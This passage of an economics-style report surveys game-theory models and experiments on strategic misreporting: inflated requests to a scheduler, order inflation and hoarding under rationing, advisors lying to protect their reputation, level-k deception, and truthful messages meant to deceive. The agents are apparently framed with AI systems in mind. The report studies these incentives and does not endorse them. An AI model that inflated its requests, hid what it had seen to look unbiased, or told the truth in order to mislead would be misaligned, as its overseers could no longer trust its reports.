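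Suppose true values and quirks vary equally, and the penalty for deceiving has a weight of 1. When the penalty for lying has a weight of 10, Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations give an average inflation of 0.05 standard deviations and leave the reader with 48% of its original uncertainty. When that weight is 0.1, average inflation rises to 9.1 standard deviations, but only 1% of the uncertainty remains. More inflated reports can thus be far more informative, although the sender's own penalties are about 16 times as high in the second case.

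This requires readers to know how much each sender inflates. As in the one-in-ten case, subtracting the average inflation still leaves errors in individual reports. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study senders that differ in how easily they can inflate. As the stakes rise, the senders' behaviour reveals more about how easily they can inflate and less about what the reader wants to know. Showing the reports to more readers can make them less informative for the existing readers.

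Readers also need to know what a sender would say if it had no reason to exaggerate. In Bertomeu (2026), *Private Languages*, each sender measures its report against a private standard, such as an internal score, that the reader cannot see, so the same fact produces a range of reports. Two differently trained agents might both be 80% sure of an answer, and one might call it "likely" and the other "almost certain" without either exaggerating. Bertomeu finds that reports can still reveal nearly everything when the penalty for departing from the private standard is small, but only because senders exaggerate so much that the differences between their standards hardly matter. If the reporting scale has limits, reports can still bunch at its ends.

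Newcomers can disrupt a convention even if everyone knows the sender's bias. Take the many-reader case with *b* = 1 and a tenth of the readers naive, so that the sender adds 10. Enough naive readers then join to make up half the audience. In the new equilibrium the sender would add only 2, but the experienced readers at first still subtract 10. The sender's best response is to add 6, so the experienced readers act on a figure 4 below the truth. If they learn to subtract 6, the sender adds 4, and as they keep adjusting, it adds 3, then 2.5. Until this settles, the experienced readers make errors they did not make before.

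A newcomer that reports truthfully gets less than it needs, because readers discount its reports too. Once readers know that some senders are honest, the right discount can also depend on how bold the claim is. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) finds that a sceptical reader may even respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. This can make sense if a very bold claim is a sign that the sender is not honest.

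Casella and colleagues end by asking why anything should still deter lying once everyone understands what the words really mean. If an exaggerated request no longer feels or counts as a lie, *k* falls and the inflation *b*/*k* grows. Readers would then have to keep relearning how much to subtract, and if the scale has a maximum, more and more reports would bunch there.

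## Why would an honest agent distort its own reports or actions?

The exaggeration discussed so far comes from senders that want the reader to do something other than what the facts call for. A population may contain only a few of these. The other agents don't want to mislead anyone, but they deal with readers, suppliers and rivals that expect misreporting, and this can give them reasons to distort their own reports. They may face the same discount as exaggerators, compete with them for a limited supply, or want to avoid being mistaken for one.

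### A discount that everyone shares

In the one-in-ten example, nine agents stated exactly what they needed, one added 20 units, and the scheduler subtracted 2 from every request. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the agents and the scheduler all respond to each other. The size of a request still doesn't show who sent it, so the scheduler does best to subtract the average inflation, *m*, from every request.

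Each agent dislikes receiving the wrong amount and also dislikes lying. A well-meaning agent that adds *r* to its true need receives *r* − *m* more than it needs, and it chooses *r* to minimise

4(*r* − *m*)² + *r*².

The best choice is *r* = 0.8*m*, so the agent offsets four-fifths of the discount. A strategic agent dislikes lying just as much but wants 25 units more than it needs. It therefore adds 0.8(*m* + 25), which is 20 if the scheduler subtracts nothing, as in the original example. With one strategic agent in ten, the average inflation is

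*m* = 0.9 × 0.8*m* + 0.1 × 0.8(*m* + 25) = 0.8*m* + 2,

which gives *m* = 10. The well-meaning agents add 8 units each and the strategic agent adds 28. The table shows what happens to a job that needs 50 units. Its last row is for a lone truth-committed agent in a large population with these proportions.

| Agent | Requests | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 58 | 48 |
| Strategic | 78 | 68 |
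| Truth-committed | 50 | 40 |

The original ten agents add a total of 100 units to their requests, and 72 of these come from the nine honest agents. Only one agent wants more than it needs, but the discount has risen fivefold, from 2 to 10, because each extra unit of discount leads every agent to add another 0.8 units, which the scheduler then subtracts as well.

The scheduler's mean squared error is still 36, and every agent receives the same amount as when honest agents reported their true needs and the scheduler subtracted 2.

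The senders bear the extra loss. By the formula above, each well-meaning agent has a loss of 80, of which 64 comes from lying. If all nine reported their true needs, the strategic agent would add 21.7, the scheduler would subtract 2.2, and each of the nine would lose 19. But none of them can bring this about alone, because an agent that stops inflating while the rest continue receives 10 units too little and loses 400. Even if the other eight reported truthfully, the ninth could cut its loss from 19 to less than 4 by adding 1.7 units.

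For the general case, let *p* be the share of strategic agents and *B* the extra amount each of them wants. Let *k* be the weight an agent puts on lying relative to the weight it puts on receiving the right amount, which is 1/4 in the example. Well-meaning agents then add *m*/(1 + *k*), strategic agents add (*m* + *B*)/(1 + *k*), and the average inflation is

*m* = *pB*/*k*.

This is the *b*/*k* of the lying-cost model in the previous section, with the population's average bias, *pB*, in place of *b*. For *p* = 0.1 and *B* = 25, it gives these results:

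| Weight on lying *k* | Scheduler subtracts | Each honest agent adds | The strategic agent adds | Honest agents' share of all inflation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 45% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 8 | 28 | 72% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 22.7 | 45.5 | 82% | 46 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 247.5 | 272.3 | 89% | 55 |

As agents lose less by lying, inflation grows without limit, and nearly all of it comes from honest agents, only because there are more of them. But the scheduler's error never exceeds 56, because it depends only on the gap between honest and strategic requests, which is *B*/(1 + *k*) and never exceeds 25.

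Truth-committed agents reduce inflation, much as naive readers did in the previous section. If they make up a share *t* of the population, the average inflation falls to *pB*/(*k* + *t*). For example, if five of the nine honest agents are truth-committed, the scheduler subtracts 3.3 instead of 10. Those five each receive 3.3 units too little, while the four well-meaning agents each receive only 0.7 too little. The scheduler's error rises to 43 because honest agents no longer all inflate by the same amount and it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

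The illustration assumes that agents know the average inflation and that the scale has no upper limit. But an honest agent doesn't need much sophistication to start exaggerating. The unbiased sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also learned, by trial and error, to exaggerate to offset a reader's caution.

### Competing for a limited supply

Honest agents may also inflate their requests when nobody discounts them, if the requests determine how a limited supply is shared. Suppose two buyers each need 60 units of computing time. The supplier has 80 units, divides them in proportion to the orders, and accepts no order above 120. If both buyers order 60, each receives 40. If one orders 120 and the other still orders 60, they receive 53.3 and 26.7. Even if the second buyer wants only its fair share of 40, it has to order 120 too. Both buyers then order twice what they need, and each receives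 40, the same as if both had ordered honestly.

A buyer that wants all 60 units will order 120 whether its rival orders 60 or 120. A fair-minded buyer, which wants exactly 40, should choose its order based on what it expects its rival to order. If both buyers are fair-minded and know this about each other, any pair of equal orders between 40 and 120 is an equilibrium, including the honest pair.

But even a small doubt about the other buyer removes the honest equilibrium. Suppose each fair-minded buyer minimises the squared difference between its share and 40, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its rival is greedy and will order 120. If it expects a fair-minded rival to order 60, its own best order is about 64. Going slightly above a fair-minded rival hardly matters, because the squared error of a small miss is tiny, while the extra units bring the buyer noticeably closer to 40 if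 the rival turns out to be greedy. The rival reasons in the same way, so each always wants to order a little more than the other until both reach 120. That is the only equilibrium, and it stays the only one however small the chance of greed, as long as it isn't zero. (A dislike of lying, or a penalty for ordering too much, would stop the climb earlier.)

Without the limit of 120, two buyers that wanted all 60 units would each try to order three times as much as the other. Lariviere and Cachon's *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (1999) finds that proportional allocation may have no equilibrium. When it has none, a retailer can justify any order above its need. Their other 1999 paper, *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, shows that a broad class of allocation rules leads retailers to order more than they need, while another class leads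 them to order exactly what they need. The incentive to inflate orders therefore depends on how the supplier allocates its stock as well as on scarcity.

In practice, a buyer that orders too much risks receiving it all. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, modeled this risk with identical retailers supplied by one manufacturer. The retailers order before they know either their own demand or how much the manufacturer will produce, and they lose money on every unsold unit and every missed sale. The manufacturer fills every order if it produces enough, and otherwise divides what it has in proportion to the orders. Lee and colleagues proved that retailers in equilibrium order at least as much as they would if supply were unlimited, and more under mild conditions.

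Companies mostly inflate their orders when demand rises. A retailer whose sales jump suspects that other retailers have seen the same jump and are placing large orders, so it expects a shortage and orders even more. A wholesaler that expects the manufacturer to run short does the same, and retailers that doubt whether the wholesaler will get enough pad their own orders in response. Orders therefore vary more than sales, and the variation grows with distance from the final customer. Lee and colleagues list this as one of four causes of the "bullwhip effect", the tendency of swings in demand to grow as they pass up a supply chain.

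In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), the same three researchers describe several cases. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and the company could not tell real demand from resellers' attempts to get a bigger allocation. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars. Motorola could not meet demand for mobile phones during the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993, so distributors ordered far too many towards the end of 1994 in case of another shortage. Motorola reported record earnings for that quarter, but its shares fell almost 10% when investors realised dealers were overstocked.

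These distributors may not have wanted more than their share. They were protecting themselves against a shortage that they expected partly because they expected others to over-order. But the supplier could no longer learn from their orders what they needed. In the example with two buyers, the supplier sees orders for 240 units when the buyers need only 120. It would see the same orders if each buyer needed 41 units, although the shortage would then be 2 units instead of 40. Lee and colleagues conclude that such orders have "little or even negative informational value" to a manufacturer planning its production. Lariviere and Cachon add that a supplier whose allocation rule encourages buyers to inflate their orders may build more capacity than it would under a rule that leads them to order truthfully, and that even this larger capacity will look far too small compared with the orders.

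People inflate their orders less than this theory predicts. In the experiment in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, subjects played two retailers under proportional allocation for money, and they inflated their orders substantially less than the equilibrium predicted. But Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found the opposite error when demand is uncertain, with theory overstating how often people order truthfully. The equilibria are therefore a better guide to the direction of the incentives than to how much people distort their orders.

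### Hoarding without a false report

A supplier can remove the reason for false orders and still face distorted behaviour. Suppose it fills orders one after another until it runs out. A store that needs 100 units gains nothing by ordering 200, because it may well receive all 200. The store therefore orders exactly the amount it wants delivered, but that amount depends on whether it expects other stores to empty the warehouse.

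Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, found this behaviour in the records of a Chinese supermarket chain. The data covered 73 large stores that shared one distribution centre, with 3,251 combinations of store and product over 1,370 days. The centre filled orders in the sequence it received them, and the staff who placed the stores' orders could see how much stock the centre had left. When the centre's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, it filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times.

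When stock was low, the chance that a store ordered a given product on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8%, an increase of about a third. Stores that wanted to leave something for others would have ordered less often. Of the 61 stores with enough data, 60 showed the same pattern. Bray and colleagues estimate that this hoarding increased the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%, and they describe their results as the first hard evidence that buyers respond strategically to rationing.

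They compare it to a bank run, and their model explains why the stores all take stock at the same time. Each store normally keeps one unit of a product that will go out of date at an unknown time. While the centre has plenty of stock, it makes sense to leave the rest there. Once the centre has only just enough to give every store the private reserve it would want, all the stores take their reserves at once. For example, suppose running out costs nine times as much as being left with an unsold unit, and each store expects nine more customers before the product goes out of date. With enough stores, their formula implies that each store's stock jumps from 1 unit to 21 as soon as the centre's stock falls to 20 units per store. The run makes every store worse off on average, because goods that could have gone wherever customers appeared are now divided among the stores.

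An agent committed to telling the truth can order early without breaking that commitment. If it needs 60 units, it will not claim to need 120, but it may ask for the 60 earlier than it otherwise would and say openly that it is doing so. The supplier's stock can still run out too soon, even though the request is truthful. The stores in the study were responding to scarcity and to each other's likely orders, not to lies. An agent that expects rivals to get more than their share through false requests would have the same reason to act early.

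### Lying to avoid looking biased

An agent that gives advice more than once also has to consider how its advice will affect listeners' trust in it later. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that this can lead an advisor to lie even if it wants exactly what the listener wants. One example is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favours better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. If the analyst recommends better relations, listeners will think the analyst is more likely to be soft on communism and will discount the analyst's advice on other questions.

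In the model, the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For example, an investor might need to know whether an asset will do badly (0) or well (1). The advisor sees a signal that is correct with probability *g*, then says "0" or "1". The reader chooses a number and loses the squared difference between that number and the truth, so its best choice is the probability it gives to 1. A good advisor has the same loss as the reader. A biased advisor always wants the reader to choose the highest possible number, perhaps because it has a surplus of the asset to sell. The reader initially believes there is a probability *q* that the advisor is good. After the decision, everyone learns the truth, the reader revises *q*, and the two face a second decision of the same kind.

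At the second decision the advisor has no future to protect. A good one says what it has seen, and a biased one always says "1". When the truth is 1, the reader therefore hears "1" with probability *qg* + (1 − *q*), and when the truth is 0, with probability *q*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *q*). These add up to 2 − *q*, so after hearing "1" the reader chooses

(1 − *q* + *qg*)/(2 − *q*).

If the advisor is right 90% of the time, the reader chooses 0.90 after "1" when sure that the advisor is good, 0.77 when *q* is 0.8, and 0.63 when *q* is 0.5. After "0" the reader chooses 0.10 in every case, because only a good advisor would say it. An honest "1" has less effect the more the reader suspects bias. A good advisor wants it to have its full effect, so it values its reputation even if it cares only about the reader's decisions.

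At the first decision, a biased advisor must say "1" more often than a good one. Otherwise, saying "1" would not harm its reputation, and it would say "1" every time. So saying "1" always lowers the advisor's reputation, even when the advice turns out to be right. Suppose *q* starts at 0.8, accuracy is 90%, and biased advisors always say "1", as they do when they care equally about the two decisions. Saying "1" then lowers an advisor's reputation to 0.78 if the advice was right and to 0.29 if it was wrong. Saying "0" raises it to 1 either way.

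A good advisor that has seen 1 therefore has to choose between informing the reader now and being believed later. With these numbers, it tells the truth unless the second decision matters to it at least 42 times as much as the first. If the reader starts out with *q* = 0.5, that threshold falls to about 14. In this comparison, at least, a good advisor is more willing to lie to a reader who is already suspicious.

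### How caring more about reputation can destroy information

A good advisor cares more about its reputation the more the second decision matters to it. Morris proves that if that decision matters enough, the only equilibrium at the first decision is babbling, in which the reader learns nothing about either the truth or the advisor.

This happens because lying adds less to the current expected loss as more good advisors do it. The table applies his model to a reader with *q* = 0.8 and an advisor that is right 90% of the time, and still assumes that biased advisors always say "1". The last column shows how much the current expected loss increases when a good advisor that has seen 1 says "0" instead.

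| Good advisors that say "0" after seeing 1 | Reader's choice after "0" | Reader's choice after "1" | Reputation after a correct "1" | Current cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| half | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| nine in ten | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

When good advisors avoid saying "1", anyone who says it is more likely to be biased, so saying it hurts an advisor's reputation more. The reader also learns less from either message, so a lie does less harm to the current decision. Both changes encourage more good advisors to lie. Eventually biased advisors also lose their reason to say "1", because nobody believes it and it makes them look biased. Once good and biased advisors talk alike, the reader no longer learns anything from hearing "0".

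In Morris's model, a good advisor that wants to stand out must accept the harm done by misleading the reader, and that harm disappears when the reader stops listening. The situation is different when a good advisor can prove itself by giving up a fixed amount of something, such as money, because a stronger wish to stand out then makes it more willing to give that up.

The reader's decisions are less well informed but still unbiased on average, since its average choice stays at one half whatever the advisors do. The loss is certain only when the first decision is unimportant compared with the second. Reputation also has benefits, because a biased advisor may give more honest advice to protect its reputation, and the reader may learn whom to trust. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm. If the harm is larger, the reader would do better if it could commit to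 ignoring what the first round of advice revealed about the advisor.

The result depends on what kinds of bias the reader suspects. If advisors could be biased in either direction, and the two biases were equally likely, good advisors could always tell the truth in this two-message model, because neither message would look worse than the other. Concern for their reputation could also keep advisors honest if they could later prove what they had seen. Good advisors who liked telling the truth for its own sake, as a truth-committed agent does, would have a reason to say "1" even to a reader who did not believe them, which makes it more likely that the reader could eventually tell them apart from biased advisors. Until then, a truth-committed advisor's honesty reduces its influence.

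### Do people lie to avoid looking biased?

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a one-round version of this incentive with 80 students. Half of them played consultants who knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to a client and which was worth nothing. The client could follow the consultant's recommendation or take an outside option with a random value between $0 and $10. If the client took the outside option, the consultant earned nothing. A consultant who seems biased therefore loses the client at once instead of losing influence later.

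In the baseline, consultants received a neutral payment of $8 whichever project the client chose. In another treatment, the payment was biased: they earned $10 if the client chose A and $5 if the client chose B, and clients knew this. In the treatment that tests the argument, each consultant was equally likely to have the neutral or the biased payment, and the client did not know which. Recommending A then looks suspicious, so a neutral consultant has a reason to recommend B even when A is better. The table shows how often consultants made false recommendations in the last five of ten rounds.

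| Consultant's payment | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, and the client knows | 11% | 10% |
| Biased towards A, and the client knows | 41% | 13% |
| Neutral, but the client is unsure | 13% | 51% |
| Biased towards A, but the client is unsure | 56% | 19% |

In the suspicious-looking case, when A was better, neutral consultants recommended the wrong project about five times as often once clients could no longer see how the consultants were paid. They learned to do this over the rounds. A recommended project was the better one about 90% of the time in the baseline, but only about 66% of the time when clients were unsure about the payment.

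Clients were right to be wary of recommendations for A and accepted only 52% of them. They accepted 72% of recommendations for B, but given how often consultants actually lied, they would have done best to accept 66%. Chung and Harbaugh suggest that some clients did not realise that uncertainty about bias also gives neutral consultants a reason to lie, but they caution that their sample was too small to settle this.

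If nobody minded lying, recommendations in this last case should have carried no information. But the consultants' recommendations were still useful. The consultants also differed greatly in how often they lied when they stood to gain. Of the 40 consultants, 7 lied at least 80% of the time in those cases and 8 lied less than 20% of the time. This variation fits the paper's assumption that people dislike lying to different degrees.

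The experiment is good evidence that suspicion can make unbiased people lie, but the neutral consultants were not well-meaning in the sense used here. They earned money only if the client chose a project, so they lied to make a sale, not to inform the client better. A closer test would pay the advisor for the quality of the client's decisions over several rounds. All groups also went through the treatments in the same order, and Chung and Harbaugh note that the biased consultants' higher rate of lying under uncertainty may partly reflect earlier learning. That explanation is less plausible for the neutral consultants, who had learned to favour A in an earlier treatment but then lied in favour of B.

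### Which distortions can a reader undo?

A reader can correct distorted reports only if agents with different information still send different reports. They do when the reader applies the same discount to every report, so honest agents' inflation doesn't mislead a reader that knows the average inflation. The harm falls on the senders, who either bear the disutility of lying or refuse to inflate and receive less than they need. Information is lost only if the scale has a maximum and requests bunch there, as in the previous section.

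If over-ordering is free, competition for shares leads every buyer to order the maximum of 120, and nobody can tell from the orders who needed 41 units and who needed 60. If two buyers needed 70 and 50, honest orders would have divided the 80 units into about 47 and 33, but when both order the maximum, they get 40 each. When over-ordering is risky, as in the model by Lee and colleagues, orders can still reflect needs, and the losses come mainly from producing and storing the wrong amounts. Hoarding causes similar losses even though the orders are truthful.

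Concern for reputation removes the most information from reports, because it leads good advisors that have seen opposite things to say the same thing. A reader that receives a "0" cannot tell whether the advisor saw 0 or saw the opposite and is protecting its reputation, even if the reader knows exactly how often each happens. Honest agents that inflate a number by a predictable amount are therefore much less of a problem than those that leave out whatever a biased agent would also have said, because the reader can correct for the inflation.

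## What happens when agents reason only a few steps ahead?

Agents that have dealt with each other many times may have learned what to expect, as an equilibrium requires, but agents that meet for the first time have to work it out. This is hard because each agent's best choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) reviews experiments in which people faced unfamiliar games, and finds that they usually start from a simple guess about the others and think a few steps ahead from there.

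Level-k reasoning models agents that think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 agent follows some simple rule, a level-1 agent chooses its best response to level 0, a level-2 agent chooses its best response to level 1, and so on. Every agent above level 0 understands the game and responds optimally to what it expects the others to do. Its only mistake is to assume that they think fewer steps ahead than it does. Level-0 agents may exist only as the first guess from which the others start.

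Much depends on how level-0 agents are assumed to behave. In games without messages, researchers usually assume that they choose at random. But as Cai and Wang (2003) point out in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, random reports are already a babbling equilibrium, so higher levels would have nothing to respond to. Models of reporting therefore start with a truthful sender and a naive reader. Crawford justifies this by arguing that people who receive a message, even from an enemy, first work out what it literally means and only then consider the sender's motive.

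### From 0.5 to the top of the scale

Suppose the true value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and senders above level 0 have a bias of 0.1, so they want the reader to act on 0.6. A level-1 sender expects a naive reader and reports 0.6. A level-1 reader expects this sender and subtracts 0.1. (By convention, a reader expects a sender of its own level, and a sender expects a reader one level lower.)

| Level | Sender reports | Reader subtracts |
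|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the earlier case, fully rational agents continued these additions and subtractions forever. Here each agent stops after its own number of steps, so its report still depends on the truth.

By level 5, the sender has to report about 1.0, and reports bunch at the top of the scale, as they did with lying costs. A level-5 reader that hears 1.0 knows only that the true value is between about 0.5 and 1, so it acts on about 0.75.

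### When sender and reader are at different levels

Away from the ends of the scale, a level-*j* sender and a level-*k* reader produce an action of *x* + (*j* − *k*)*b*. The reader gets the right answer only if the two levels are equal, and a biased sender gets exactly what it wants only if it is one level above the reader. With a true value of 0.5, the reader acts on these figures:

| Sender reports | Reader subtracts 0 | Reader subtracts 0.1 | Reader subtracts 0.2 |
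|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (truthful) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Too much trust mostly benefits the sender at the reader's expense, while too much suspicion of an honest sender harms both. A naive reader that meets a level-2 sender acts on 0.7, which is 0.2 above the true value of 0.5 but only 0.1 above the 0.6 the sender wanted. A level-2 reader that meets a truthful sender acts on 0.3, which is 0.2 below the true value, and the sender wanted the reader to act on that true value.

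A reader that is unsure of the sender's level does best with a moderate correction. If the three reports in the table are equally likely, subtracting 0.1 from the report gives a mean squared error of 0.0067. Subtracting 0.2 gives 0.0167, the same as believing every report.

A well-meaning sender whose estimate is 0.5 could report 0.7 to a reader that subtracts 0.2, so that the reader ends up at 0.5. But when the two first meet, the sender has to guess the discount. If the reader is naive and subtracts nothing, the adjustment misleads it into acting on 0.7.

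Crawford illustrates excessive suspicion with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee along an easy main road or the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick to scare him away from an unguarded road, so he takes the Huarong Road and is caught. Had he taken the fires at face value, as a sign of soldiers, he would have chosen the main road and escaped.

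### Mixing simple and fully rational players

Some agents in a population may think only a few steps ahead while others work out everything, including how many simple agents there are. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models this mixture using the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais, and then landed at Normandy while the Germans overdefended Calais. Crawford wants to explain why the Germans would believe an enemy's easily faked message. There is also a second puzzle: if the Allies expected the Germans to believe it, why didn't they pretend to be heading for Normandy and take Calais, the better target? (Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex.)

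In the model, an attacker announces a target, which doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff. The attacker then chooses where to attack while the defender simultaneously chooses where to defend. In the main example, the attacker gains 1.4 by attacking an undefended Calais, 1 by attacking an undefended Normandy, and nothing by attacking a defended target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If everyone is fully rational, the announcement carries no information. The attacker goes to Calais 42% of the time (1/2.4), the defender guards Normandy 42% of the time, and the attacker gains 0.58 on average.

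Crawford then adds simple players who use level-k reasoning. With only two targets, an attacker can deceive a defender who expects a lie only by telling the truth, so successive levels alternate between lying and telling the truth. Simple attackers are therefore either liars or truth-tellers, and simple defenders either believe the announcement or expect an attack on the other target. Simple attackers always attack Calais, whatever they announce. Rational players know how common each kind of player is but not which kind they face.

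Crawford (2001), in an earlier version of *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, derives the conditions for each outcome. Take a population in which 60% of attackers are liars, 20% truth-tellers and 20% rational, while 45% of defenders are believers, 15% inverters and 40% rational. Crawford's formulas give these results:

| Player | Behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling attacker | announces Calais, attacks Calais | 0.21 |
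| Lying attacker | announces Normandy, attacks Calais | 0.63 |
| Rational attacker | announces Calais, attacks Normandy | 0.85 |
| Believing defender | guards the announced target | −1.04 |
| Inverting defender | guards the other target | −0.28 |
| Rational defender | always guards Calais | −0.20 |

The rational defender guards Calais even though it knows that rational attackers will go to Normandy. Only a liar would announce Normandy, and a liar will attack Calais. An announcement of Calais is equally likely to come from a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or from a rational attacker, who will attack Normandy. Losing Calais is worse than losing Normandy, so the defender's best choice is to guard Calais and accept that it will sometimes lose Normandy.

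This also answers the second puzzle. If a rational attacker announced Normandy and attacked Calais, it would beat only the believers and gain 1.4 × 0.45, or 0.63. By announcing Calais and attacking Normandy, it beats both the believers and the rational defenders and gains 0.85. Crawford calculates that, with three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller, this outcome requires fewer than 58% of defenders to be believers and fewer than 26% of attackers to be rational. If more than 58% of defenders are believers, the rational attacker does better by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais.

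When most players on both sides are rational, the rational players end up protecting the simple ones. Suppose 80% of attackers and 60% of defenders are rational, with 30% of defenders believers and 10% inverters. After an announcement of Calais, only the inverters among the simple defenders guard Normandy, so rational defenders guard it 53% of the time. After an announcement of Normandy, the believers already guard it, so rational defenders guard it only 19% of the time. In both cases, 42% of all defenders guard Normandy, the same proportion as in a fully rational population. No announcement works better than any other, and liars, truth-tellers and rational attackers all gain 0.58. Rational attackers balance their choices in a similar way, so believers lose no more than anyone else.

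Rational players do this out of self-interest, because the other side could exploit any imbalance. Crawford suggests that if more successful kinds of player become more common, rational players will multiply until they lose their advantage, and simple players can then survive alongside them. In this model, the two sides' interests are completely opposed, whereas senders and readers of reports usually share some interests, so the percentages don't carry over. A reader's best response still depends on how many simple senders it expects.

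### Do people think this way?

In an experiment published in 2006, Cai and Wang tested the reporting game directly. In each round, a sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and reported a number to a reader, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The reader earned most by matching the true number, and the sender earned most if the reader's choice exceeded the true number by a known amount, the bias. The subjects, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, switched roles at random and never met the same partner twice. After each round, both saw the true number and what each had earned.

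The correlations in the three main sessions show a lot of what economists call overcommunication, if its signs include both reports that are more informative and readers who are more trusting than predicted for the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Truth and report: predicted | found | Report and action: predicted | found | Truth and action: predicted | found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
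| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.21 |

As Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, a larger bias made reports less useful. But senders were more truthful and readers more trusting than in equilibrium, except at the smallest bias. This did not always improve decisions. With a bias of 1.2 or 2, the reader's action followed the truth slightly less closely than predicted, as one would expect if senders and readers were often at different levels of reasoning.

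With a bias of 4, readers should have ignored every report and chosen 5. That would have earned them 71.6 points on average, but they earned 65.8. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. The average over both roles was 51.4, close to the predicted 50.5, so anyone who looked only at the average payoff would have thought the subjects were playing the equilibrium.

The reports showed a pattern typical of level-1 senders. When the bias was 4, a sender who saw 1 and expected a naive reader would report 5, and 44% of reports of 5 did come from senders who had seen 1. The true number averaged 3.3 when the report was 5, lower than the 3.8 average when the report was 3.

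Cai and Wang classified individuals in one session, in which 32 people played 31 rounds at a bias of 4. They assigned a person to a level if more than 60% of that person's choices fitted it. A "sophisticated" player responds optimally to what the other subjects actually did. The last two columns show the average points each strategy would have earned against the other subjects.

| Level | Senders | Readers | Sender's expected points | Reader's expected points |
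|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 22.8 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 46.1 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 48.7 | 71.6 |
| Sophisticated | 4 | 9 | 50.3 | 76.6 |
| Unclassified | 8 | 6 | – | – |

Senders gained most from the first step away from honesty. Readers also gained a lot from the first step, but a level-1 reader still did hardly better than one who ignored all reports. The level-1 reader acted on 1 after a report of 5 and on 3 after a report of 7, which was too large a correction because some senders were truthful. The sophisticated reader acted on 3 and 4 in those cases.

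The classification is only partly decisive. A bias of 4 covers half the scale, so the chain of reasoning ends quickly. A level-2 sender always reports 9, and a level-2 reader always chooses 5, just as an equilibrium reader would. Level-2 and sophisticated senders differ only when the true number is 1. About a quarter of the subjects fitted no level, and the model matched the overall results well only when Cai and Wang assumed that they acted like level 0 half the time and chose at random the other half. A rival model, in which players have correct expectations but make random mistakes, also fitted the pattern of communication fairly well.

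The subjects showed no clear sign of learning over the 31 rounds, although they saw the result of each round. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume and colleagues, in which senders came to reveal less and readers became less gullible. That experiment lasted 60 rounds, and its subjects saw a summary of what other pairs had done.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer also found overcommunication, in an experiment that Crawford describes. Senders and readers with identical interests behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. When their interests differed, senders exaggerated in the direction that would benefit them if readers were naive, but less than in equilibrium, and readers trusted them too much. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated this experiment in Taiwan, along with a simpler version, and found similar overcommunication.

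### Telling the truth in order to deceive

A sender who expects to be disbelieved may also report truthfully. *Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter 2007) measured how often this happens. Each of 285 senders in Jena, Germany, told a receiver which of two options, A or B, would earn the receiver more money. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. Receivers never learned the possible payoffs and had only the message to guide their choice. Sutter also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose.

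| What the sender did | B gains sender €1, costs receiver €1 | B gains sender €1, costs receiver €10 | B gains sender €10, costs receiver €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth, expecting belief | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| Told the truth, expecting disbelief | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Lied, expecting belief | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| Lied, expecting disbelief | 2% | 2% | 3% |

When senders had €10 to gain, 41% of them told the truth, but almost four in five of these truthful senders expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommended. Counting only false messages would therefore greatly underestimate how many senders hoped to mislead. In level-k terms, senders who told the truth to mislead were at level 2, and most of them reasoned one step too far. Across the three versions, 72% of receivers followed the message, so a truthful message meant to deceive usually led the receiver to the better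 option.

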